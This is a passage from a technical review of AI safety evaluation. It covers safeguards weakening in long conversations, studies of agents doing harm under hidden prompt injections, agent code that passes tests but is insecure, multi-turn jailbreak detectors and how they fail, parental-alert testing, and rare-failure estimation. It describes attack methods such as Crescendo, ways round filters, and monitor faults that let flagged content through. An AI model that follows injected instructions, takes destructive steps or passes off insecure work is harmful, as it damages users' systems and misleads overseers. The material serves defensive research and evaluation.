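OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and the safety experiments seem to show the same thing. But scores can also fall because the user asks for worse things, gets better at asking, or has more chances, because the judge becomes stricter, or because of the rule for ending conversations.

Repeated chances to fail could explain much of the drop in safe replies that Salmani and Lewis found. They continued each conversation even after the model had given an unsafe reply. Suppose that 4% of first replies are unsafe, that a model that has stayed safe so far has a 13% chance of giving in at each later reply, and that it never recovers once it has given in. The share of safe replies would then fall from 96% to about 48% by the sixth reply, almost exactly as in the experiment, even though the model would not become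 easier to persuade after the second reply.

This simple account does not fit the later replies. It predicts that almost none would be safe by the fifty-first, but 31% were. Some conversations may be much harder to derail than others, or models may sometimes recover. To find out whether resistance weakens, researchers would need to report how often a model that has stayed safe so far fails on its next reply. Salmani and Lewis recommend recording the time to the first unsafe reply, which would make this possible.

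There is also good evidence that the user's messages affect the model's replies. In SIM-VAIL, making a single user message calmer had a large effect on the reply. Salmani and Lewis argue that a more aggressive user cannot explain their results, but their classifier's labels for the user's messages rule out only an increase in openly harmful requests.

The judge is a less likely cause in SIM-VAIL. It scored each turn without seeing the rest of the conversation, so a disturbing history could not have made it stricter. But it did see the user's latest message, and may have scored the same reply more harshly when that message was more alarming.

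SIM-VAIL's stopping rule matters because 766 of the 810 conversations ended before the tenth turn. To sort conversations of different lengths into types, the researchers repeated each conversation's last score up to turn ten, so one that ended badly at turn four counted as bad for six turns that never happened. Their test for a rising trend also seems to use ten scores per conversation. It has 7,289 degrees of freedom, which should not exceed the number of scores, but only 6,329 turns took place.

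Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the effect of the stopping rule by continuing the shorter conversations to ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations remained the same type. The stopping rule therefore probably did not create the main pattern.

A better experiment would separate these explanations. Every conversation would be the same length, whether or not the model had failed. The researchers would then take a request from near the end and collect many replies to it, changing only the text that came before the request. They would show the judge the same surrounding text with every reply, without revealing which condition the reply came from.

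| What the model sees before replying | What it means if the replies are safer than after the full conversation |
|---|---|
| The late request alone, reworded to make sense by itself | Something about the earlier conversation weakens the model |
| The late request after an equally long, harmless conversation | The content of the conversation matters, and not just its length |
| The full conversation, with the model's bad replies replaced by good ones | The model's earlier failures lead to later ones |

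The researchers would also give the model the user's opening request on its own. If the late request got worse replies than the opening one even without the conversation history, the user had either asked for something worse or worded the request more effectively.

Existing work covers parts of this experiment. The test with GPT-4o compared the same final message with and without a conversation before it, and SIM-VAIL replaced a bad reply with a good one. These results make it likely that history can weaken a model, and that one bad reply makes another somewhat more likely. But no safety experiment has run the full set of comparisons, so we don't yet know how much of the fall in Salmani and Lewis's figures comes from history and how much from the user's persistence.

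### Harm during long tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps in response to one message. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects, isolated so that the agents could do no real damage. It scored each run mainly on the commands the agent used and the changes it made, so an agent could not pass just by writing a careful reply.

In 289 of the tasks, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the project's files or in the output of its tools. The agents did harm in 70.1% of these runs. Another 186 tasks involved no attacker, only a reasonable request that the agent could carry out safely or dangerously. For instance, an agent freeing disk space could move files elsewhere or delete a data store shared with other programs. The agents did harm in 68.3% of these runs, almost as often as under attack. In the remaining 241 tasks, something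 in the project indicated that the request would be unsafe to carry out. The agents did harm in 82.5% of these runs, the highest rate of the three.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall harm rate, at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. Opus did harm more often on the tasks without an attacker (60.2%) than on those with hidden instructions (43.7%). These percentages leave out runs where the agent could not do the task or refused without good reason. Across all runs, Opus did harm in about 47% and completed the task safely in 31%.

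These rates do not show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, because the researchers built a hazard into every task. The scoring was also strict. A run counted as harmful if either a fixed rule or a model judge flagged it, and the judge could not overrule a rule that had flagged a harmless command. The results did not depend much on the software that ran the agents. With three different programs, the average harm rate on a sample of 100 tasks stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%.

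Hu and colleagues recorded how often harm came from several coordinated steps, though they did not test whether agents become less safe as a task goes on. Coordinated steps caused the harm in about a tenth of Opus's harmful runs and 44% of DeepSeek-R1's. A monitor that checked one command at a time might therefore catch much of the harm done by Opus, provided it also had access to any warnings elsewhere in the project.

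### Work that passes its tests

An agent can also complete a task with no visible problem but leave a hidden one. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o mini. They searched the 1,030 usable results for code that ran correctly and passed the available tests but was insecure. Automated security checks flagged 252 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 170 by hand.

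In 82 of these cases the agent left out a necessary protection, in 36 it added one that was too weak, and in 52 it created a new vulnerability. One task was to repair a program that let outsiders run commands on the computer. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous part. The tests used only harmless input, so the program passed.

Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular flaws, their checks would have missed some flaws altogether, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. The 17% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agents' code has such flaws.

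Four of the systems divided the work between several copies of the model, which acted as planner, programmer, reviewer and so on. These systems produced 115 of the insecure results, and in at least 87 of those the flaw got past a reviewer. In one case the planner left out a limit on which files a program could open, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the program was complete.

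We can't calculate the reviewers' recall from this, because the researchers did not count the flaws that reviewers caught. But similar insecure solutions appeared in different systems, perhaps because they all used the same model. If so, a reviewer running on that model is likely to miss the same flaws as the programmer. A different model or a security scanner would probably be a more independent check.

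## Classifiers that judge whole conversations

In many of the long conversations described in the last section, the harm built up over several messages. Conversation-level classifiers are designed to catch such harm by combining weak evidence from the whole conversation.

### How weak evidence adds up

The failure in the running example occurs in 1 of every 20,000 conversations, so the odds that a given conversation contains it start at 1 to 19,999. Suppose a certain kind of message is twice as common in conversations with the failure as in harmless ones. One such message doubles the odds, which raises the risk to only about 0.01%. But if a conversation contains ten of these messages, and each is independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the risk to about 5%.

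A message-level filter scores each message separately, so it gives each of the ten messages a score of 0.01%. If its threshold is 1%, it will flag none of them. A classifier that accumulated evidence across messages would flag the conversation at the eighth message. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.01% would not solve the problem, because many harmless conversations also contain one such message.

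The multiplication is correct only if the messages are independent evidence. Suppose a novelist asks ten questions about poisons. The first question might double the odds that something is wrong, but the other nine add very little, because a novelist who has asked one such question will probably ask more. The true risk stays near 0.01%, and a classifier that counts ten doublings overestimates it about 500 times. To avoid this, the classifier has to judge how much new evidence each message adds to the earlier ones.

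Messages can also mean more together than separately, as with the man who asked about the class at his former girlfriend's gym. A method that scores each message on its own and adds the scores will miss the connection.

The chat filter on Roblox, an online gaming platform, provides some evidence of this weakness, and millions of children encounter it. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about 2 million chat messages on public servers, including about 88,000 that the filter had partly masked. They used a language model to check the chats in blocks of 50 messages, which flagged 7,254 blocks as possibly unsafe, and then examined flagged messages by hand until they stopped finding new kinds of problem. They found that the filter caught isolated explicit words but missed grooming and other harm that developed over a conversation. Some users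 whose messages had been masked before got around the filter by splitting their text over several lines. The study covers people talking to each other, not to a chatbot, and the filter's recall can't be calculated from it because the language model will have missed some unsafe chats too.

### Giving a judge the whole transcript

The most obvious remedy is to give a language model the whole conversation so far and ask whether anything is wrong. The monitor that OpenAI built after its agent incidents of 2026 works this way. Such a judge can connect messages that are far apart and recognise, for example, that someone is writing a novel.

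A judge that sees the whole transcript may still miss the problem. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five existing models whole dialogues in which an attacker tried to jailbreak GPT-4.1 (talk it into breaking its safety rules). When a model flagged a dialogue, the software added a warning to the user's next message. The attacks succeeded 83% of the time without warnings and 66% to 79% of the time with them, depending on which model flagged the dialogues.

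Kuo and colleagues then trained a small model on 2,177 dialogues in which people had labelled the intent of each message. With this model giving the warnings, the attack success rate fell to 41%, although one of the three attack methods still worked 90% of the time. The experiment doesn't measure recall directly, because GPT-4.1 may have ignored some correct warnings. It also doesn't show how often the new model raised false alarms in harmless conversations. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.3% to 87.2% on one of the two standard exams used to check for side effects.

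*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a chat model to judge its own conversations. Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation so far. It then makes the best case that the user means no harm and the best case that they do, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. Considering both should help with users like the novelist. Across seven attack methods, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% for the best rival defence and 74.9% with no defence. The model also answered 93.3% of requests in over-refusal tests, so it had not simply learned to decline anything sensitive.

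A judge that rereads the conversation so far after every turn reads the equivalent of 1,275 turns over a 50-turn conversation. Software can store and reuse some of the earlier computation, but the judge still adds a delay, which *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) puts at 100 to 500 milliseconds per request.

### Combining the scores of separate messages

Scoring each message separately and then combining the scores takes less compute. The simplest rule is to take the highest score, but in the worked example that is still 0.01% after ten messages. The average is no better. Corll proves that if every message has the same score, the average equals that score no matter how many messages there are.

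Corll's own detector searches the user's messages for set phrases, such as ones telling the model that it is now in developer mode. It starts with the highest score of any message, then adds up to 0.45 depending on the share of messages that matched, plus some other bonuses. It blocks the conversation if the total reaches 0.7. If all four messages in a conversation score 0.5, the average is 0.5, but Corll's total is 0.95.

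In one test, the detector caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. The first figure overstates how well it detects attacks, because Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks in this test from sentences in the categories that the detector looks for. It caught none of the attacks in two other collections, in which the attackers used innocent language. Changing the formula that combines the message scores doesn't help if every message scores zero.

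The formula also does not accumulate evidence as the worked example requires. The main bonus depends on the share of messages that match, not their number. Apart from a bonus for repeating nearly the same message, a conversation of twenty suspicious messages scores no higher than a conversation with only one message, if that message is suspicious.

A running sum accounts for the number of messages. If each score is the logarithm of the factor by which a message changes the odds, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the odds by those factors. But if ordinary messages tend to score slightly above zero, every long conversation will eventually set off the alarm.

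*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CUSUM, a method engineers have long used to detect when a process starts to go wrong. After each turn, CUSUM subtracts the average score of a harmless turn from the new score and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it falls below zero. Suppose the harmless average is 1 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. A conversation that scores 1.5 on every turn sets off the alarm on the sixth turn, but one that alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 never does, because its total never rises above 0.5.

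When the running total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream also predicts how the next three turns would go with an attacker and with a harmless user. It raises the alarm if the two predictions are far enough apart. On three collections of attacks, the alarm came an average of 1.1 to 1.2 turns before the model's first harmful reply. Five filters that scored each turn separately raised the alarm after that reply, by up to 0.9 turns. SafeDream also had a lower rate of false alarms, at 7% to 8% compared with 12% to 24% for the filters. Yan and colleagues found that most of the early warning came from the predictions, while the running total mainly reduced false alarms.

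A decaying sum gives less weight to older messages. For example, the software might multiply the old total by 0.8 before adding each new score. The effect of an early misunderstanding then fades, but weak evidence can build up only so far. With a multiplier of 0.8, any number of doublings in a row counts for at most five, so the risk in the worked example could never rise above 0.16%.

### Encoding messages, then the conversation

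*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage hierarchical model built at the security company Zscaler. In the first stage, a small language model processes each message separately and produces a list of numbers that summarises it, along with more detailed numbers for each token. In the second stage, another network compares the summaries in order and can refer back to individual words when needed.

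This saves a lot of computing. A standard language model compares every token with every other token, so 24 messages of 256 tokens each require about 38 million comparisons in every layer. Reading the messages separately takes about 1.6 million, and the second stage adds relatively few.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations. About 42% were jailbreaks, which the researchers took from published collections or generated themselves. Some of the harmless conversations resembled attacks, for instance because the user's requests gradually became more complex.

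| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same first stage, with the message summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, flagged if any of three checks is positive | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

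The comparison with averaging is the most informative because both versions use the same first stage. It shows that much of the detector's success comes from how it combines the messages. The comparison with Claude is less fair because the hierarchical detector, unlike Claude, had trained on 98,626 conversations, many of them from the same sources as the test or using the same kinds of attack. The researchers removed duplicates, but the detector still had an advantage. The detector's precision of 95.9% would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare.

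To reduce computation, the detector uses only the last 24 messages of a conversation and the first 256 tokens of each message. The test conversations averaged about nine messages, so these limits usually made little difference. In a conversation of several hundred messages, the detector would lose nearly all the history.

### The path of a conversation

Some researchers look at how a conversation moves from one message to the next and ignore what the messages mean. Software can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space, with similar messages close together. The conversation is then a path through that space, which may be long or short, direct or winding.

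*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) used such paths to predict whether an attack would succeed. It tested this on 7,525 attacks against four models, generated with Crescendo, a method that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. It measured its classifiers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

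The first classifiers scored 0.991, but they had mostly learned to measure conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks continued to the limit of eight turns, so the number of turns was enough to guess the result. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because longer conversations also have longer paths.

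Ozmen and Majumdar then used only the first six turns of the 2,926 attacks that had lasted at least that long. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The classifiers flagged about two thirds of the successful attacks, but only about 30% of their flags were correct, compared with 22% for flagging at random. Even these results may be slightly too high, because attacks that succeeded on the sixth turn still included the harmful reply. With only the first two turns, AUROC was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, which detects harmful content, was no better than chance with only the first four turns.

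So the path contains some early information, but a limited amount. A more basic limitation is that all 7,525 conversations were attacks. The experiment therefore shows that the path can help predict which attacks will work, but not that it can distinguish an attack from an ordinary conversation, which is what a monitor mainly has to do.

Length could mislead other detectors in the same way. For example, one collection in Hu and colleagues' test consists entirely of five-turn attacks. Ozmen and Majumdar sensibly recommend that researchers report results both with and without making the conversations equal in length.

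*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes a system that measures how far a conversation has drifted from the purpose the user gave at the start, but never intervenes because of drift alone. The system combines drift with signs that the user is collecting pieces of dangerous information and that the model is becoming more compliant. This caution seems right, since a harmless conversation about a holiday can easily turn to visas or a broken suitcase.

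### Notes that carry over

A detector can also keep a record of the conversation and update it as the conversation continues. *DeepContext* (2026) does this with a network that carries a memory from turn to turn. The record can be much smaller than the transcript, and in principle it can carry over to the next conversation.

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on deliberate attacks. A lonely user who suspects his neighbours of spying isn't trying to trick the model, so his messages may show none of the usual signs of manipulation. Evidence of a problem may also be spread across separate conversations over many evenings.

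OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system for tracking signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others across conversations. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, but only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't specify how long.

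OpenAI announced the summaries in May 2026, along with new training to help ChatGPT notice warning signs within a conversation. It reported that, in tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

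OpenAI gave no baselines, so we can't easily tell how good the results are. If an improvement of 50% means that safe replies became one and a half times as common, they might have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. On that reading, at most two thirds of the replies were safe before the change, because otherwise the new figure would exceed 100%. The cases were deliberately difficult, so this doesn't show how often ChatGPT failed ordinary users in distress.

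The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most summaries had small flaws, or that about five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest possible mark. A serious error, such as a false note that someone has talked about hurting people, could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but it did not report how often the system writes notes about people who are in no danger.

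The designs also differ in how much they cost to run and how much they store about the user.

| Design | Cost and delay | What it can miss | What it has to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | High, and rises with length; often a noticeable delay | Anything beyond the judge's reading limit | The full text |
| Combined scores | Very low once each message has a score | Meaning that depends on several messages together | A few numbers |
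| Hierarchical model | Moderate; it can encode each message once and reuse the result | Text beyond its limits on messages and length | Encoded recent messages |
| Path features | Low; one embedding per message and a small calculation | Most of what the messages mean | One embedding per message |
| Notes across conversations | An extra model call to write each note, then very little | Details that seemed unimportant at the time | Sensitive notes that outlast the conversation |

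Storing embeddings instead of text protects privacy only partly, because someone can sometimes reconstruct the text from them. Notes are the smallest readable record, but they may be the most intrusive, since they collect the most sensitive things a person has written.

A developer could combine designs by computing a running sum on every conversation, which takes little compute, and sending the full transcript to a judge only when the sum gets high. The judge would correct many of the false alarms, but it would never receive the conversations that the running sum missed.

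### Detections that lead to no action

A good classifier is of little use if it doesn't receive the conversation or if nothing happens when it raises an alarm. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 faults of this kind in 11 groups of software projects that developers use to build or monitor AI systems. In one case, a detector in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails correctly reported forbidden text, but the surrounding software had no instruction to block text in response, so the text went through.

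Liao sorts the faults into four kinds:

- The evidence has moved to a part of the data that the monitor does not read.
- The monitor detects the problem, but its result does not trigger the right action.
- Two records of the same event disagree, and the monitor relies on the wrong one.
- The software has started to accept a new kind of input, such as images, that the monitor does not check.

These faults can occur without causing a crash or an error message. To find them, Liao puts a harmless marker, such as a forbidden word, only in the place where the fault might be. The test then checks whether the monitor detects the marker and whether the software takes the right action. For each of the 18 cases, Liao ran this test on the versions before and after a repair. Fourteen of the faults affected an actual safety decision, such as whether to block a reply or pause an agent.

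The study does not show how common such faults are, because Liao looked for them mainly in public reports of fixes. Liao confirmed none in a random sample of 55 software changes. Still, conversation-level monitors may be especially vulnerable, because they need the complete history in the right order, and a change to how an application stores messages could truncate it. A developer that tests its classifier only on saved transcripts would miss this fault.

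### The test of ChatGPT's parental alerts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk in the teenager's conversations. *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026), from the advocacy group Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports an outside test of these alerts. After OpenAI launched a new version for teenagers in August, testers sent 450 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent's account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. An earlier run of 990 prompts had also produced two alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

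The prompts covered many conditions, including some for which OpenAI does not promise alerts, and a sensible system wouldn't send a parent 251 separate messages about one child. The results therefore don't show that the system detects fewer than 1% of crises. A better measure would be how many teenagers in danger had a parent who received an alert in time.

A second test came closer to that. The Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from less than five minutes to an hour. In every conversation, the teenager explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

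OpenAI replied that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that much of the alert testing took place before the linking was complete. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the findings inaccurate for this reason, and notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusions but did not report how many accounts fell into each group.

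The strength of the evidence against the system depends on that number. If six accounts had been linked for long enough, six conversations without an alert would still be compatible with a system that catches up to 39% of such conversations, which would be poor but not a total failure. The evidence would be much stronger if all of the accounts had been linked for long enough. There is also a problem with the three-hour requirement itself. A parent who had just linked the accounts could reasonably have believed that the alerts were already working, and OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only after the test.

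The Youth AI Safety Institute suspects that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations and not on how serious a single disclosure is. This fits its results, and a system that accumulates evidence might well behave this way. But the new accounts were also free, while the one with the two later alerts was paid, and the accounts may have been linked for different lengths of time. A fairer test would use accounts of the same type, all linked several days before the test. Half would have a history of conversations about crises and half would have only homework questions, and the testers would then hold the same conversation on every account.

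## Estimating and forecasting very rare failures

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request less than once in a million replies. By the rule of three, that would take 3 million harmless replies, and the next request would need another 3 million. Statisticians have methods that need fewer samples. The developer can sample from a version of the model that fails more often and correct for the difference (importance sampling), approach the failure in stages (multilevel splitting), or measure the risk of a modest number of prompts and extrapolate to the worst of a much larger number (tail forecasting).

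Wu and Hilton posed the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They studied very small models and a very simple kind of event, in which the model produces one particular next token. Later researchers have applied similar methods to whole replies.

### What 10,000 replies can reveal

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one reply per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attempt to trick the models. They collected one reply to each request at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1. A model judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

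| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, each giving a harmful reply to only about five requests. With 10,000 replies per request, they are ten points apart. The change in temperature may account for some of the increase, but most of it must come from repetition. The last column counts a request even if only one reply in 10,000 was harmful, so it doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B usually grants these requests.

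Mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would find a "harmful" reply to about 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. Olmo-3-7B's figure is only 17.9%, so the judge's false alarm rate is at most about 1 in 50,000 if false alarms are equally likely on every request. False alarms at that rate would explain less than a quarter of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's replies more often.

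Collecting 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute and still usually misses failures that happen once in a million tries, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling.

### Importance sampling

For one fixed prompt, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes the reply *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if that reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The per-query risk is the sum of *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible replies. Now take an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the copy writes *x*. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

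risk = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The last expression is an average over replies from the copy, so the tester can estimate it by sampling those replies, scoring each harmful one *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and each harmless one zero, and averaging the scores. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

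Suppose only one harmful reply is possible. The original writes it once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in 5. Its weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. If the tester samples 100 replies from the copy and 20 are harmful, the estimate is 20 × 0.0005/100 = 0.0001, which is the original's true rate. The standard error is about 20% of that rate. To get the same standard error by sampling the original, the tester would need about 250,000 replies.

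### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

Now suppose the original can also fail in a second way, such as by giving the dangerous information inside a short story. It does this once in 10,000 tries too, so the true risk is 0.0002. But the altered copy is blunter and writes the story only once in 100,000 tries. The story's weight is 0.0001/0.00001, or 10, which is 20,000 times the weight of the blunt reply.

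If the tester samples 1,000 replies from the copy, there is a 99% chance that none of them is the story, and the estimate will then be about 0.0001, half the true risk. In the remaining 1% of tests, the story will usually turn up once and add 10/1,000 to the average, making the estimate about 50 times the true risk. The average over many such tests is still exactly right, but hardly any single test gives an estimate close to the true risk.

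Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. With *N* samples, the squared standard error, as a fraction of the squared true risk, is

(1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *r* is the share of the copy's replies that are failures. *D* measures how far the copy's mixture of failures differs from the original's, and is zero if the mixtures match. Making the copy fail more often reduces the first term. But if the copy fails in only one of the ways that the original does, *D* can become very large. In the example with the story, *D* is about 5,000, and the tester would need 625,000 samples to bring the standard error down to 20%, five times as many as the 125,000 needed with ordinary sampling.

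Long replies make this worse because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the copy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% lower than the original does, the reply's weight is more than 28,000 times what it would be if the probabilities matched.

A tester can limit the damage by taking half the samples from the original model and calculating the weights for the combined set, so that no weight exceeds 2. But the tester will find the story only about as often as with ordinary sampling, so the estimate still requires many samples.

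The problem is also hard to notice from the samples. In 99% of tests, all of the roughly 200 harmful replies would have exactly the same weight, and the result would look excellent. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot use the observed weights to prove that the copy covers unseen failures.

### How well importance sampling has worked

Angell and colleagues made an altered copy of each model and found that estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. This method, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and about 500 were enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions, and it reduced the number of samples most when the failure was rarest.

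This check does not cover the very rare failures for which the method would be most useful. The researchers left out requests with no failures in the 10,000 ordinary replies, since they had nothing to compare the estimates with. Even one failure in 10,000 is a poor reference, because the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

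Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probability they could calculate another way. In most of their tests, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in the reply. A model gives a probability even to tokens it does not pick, so the researchers could add up the token's chances of appearing and learn from every reply, including those without the token. This gave them reliable estimates for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

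They used two models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered copy. On GPT-2, using 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth for a typical event rarer than one in ten million. That margin is wide, but it would be enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. These were good conditions for the method, because a token is much easier to define than a harmful reply and the researchers could direct the copy straight towards it. Replies that a judge would consider harmful may be a harder target.

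### Rewording and risk

More efficient estimation also let Angell and colleagues study in more detail how wording affects risk. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. Many of the rewordings had risks several orders of magnitude above or below the original's. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

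Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the researchers checked it with new samples, collecting 100 ordinary replies to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. The effect is therefore real, although the worst rewording is by definition not typical. It also fits what Zhou and colleagues found with fewer rewordings.

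### Multilevel splitting

Another way to estimate a small probability is to write it as a product of larger ones. If a conversation must pass through six stages to become dangerous, and has a 10% chance of passing each stage it reaches, the probability that it passes all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

The tester starts with 1,000 conversations, and about 100 reach the first stage. The tester discards the rest, copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, and lets each copy continue with new random draws. After six rounds, the tester multiplies the six observed fractions to get the estimate. If the copies behaved independently, the standard error would be about 23% of the true value after 6,000 partial conversations. Ordinary sampling would need over 18 million complete conversations to match that precision. In practice the advantage is smaller because copies of the same conversation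 share a history.

Splitting depends on a score that measures progress towards the failure. If the tester ranks conversations by how hostile they sound, splitting will discard the friendly ones, and the estimate may leave out cases where the model gives out dangerous instructions in a cheerful tone. Splitting also helps little when a failure happens in a single step. In the example at the start of this reference, one unlikely draw made a reply begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", so there were no intermediate stages to observe.

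*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to single replies. The method generates many replies at once, pausing at intervals to group unfinished replies that seem to be heading for similar outcomes. It then copies replies in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Every token still comes from the original model, so the estimate is correct on average even if the groups are badly chosen.

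The method is inefficient when the groups are poorly chosen. In one test, a tiny story-writing model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of turning a children's story toxic. With 14,336 replies per run, ordinary sampling would have found no toxic story in about 84% of runs. The best results came from grouping the replies first by the model's internal activity, then by how toxic the text already was. One such version found no toxic story in only 2.9% of runs and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With random groups, the method was about five times less efficient than ordinary sampling. Even the good version's estimates varied widely. Their average over 40 runs was within 5% of the reference value, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself.

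Liu and colleagues also compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on StrongREJECT requests, using 1,024 samples for each. Llama-3.1-8B complied with a request about illegal goods 0.25% of the time. The new method's average estimate was 0.31%, and the older method's was 0.57%. The new method's estimates were also closer for a disinformation request and a harassment request, but it showed a clear advantage over simply counting failures only for the illegal-goods request. The other two had risks of 2.6% and 3.8%, which are not rare. At those rates, an estimate from counting failures in 1,024 ordinary replies would have a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, about as good as the new method's reported spread of 0.5 to 0.8.

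A more distinctive benefit of Liu and colleagues' method is that its samples can be reused if the definition of harm changes after the test. For another story prompt, they lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. Their new estimates from the old samples stayed within 15% of the reference value, and mostly within about 2%. Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new probability by 58% because it had concentrated its samples on replies that met the old definition. Developers revise their policies often, so reusing samples could save a lot of repeated testing.

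### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of error

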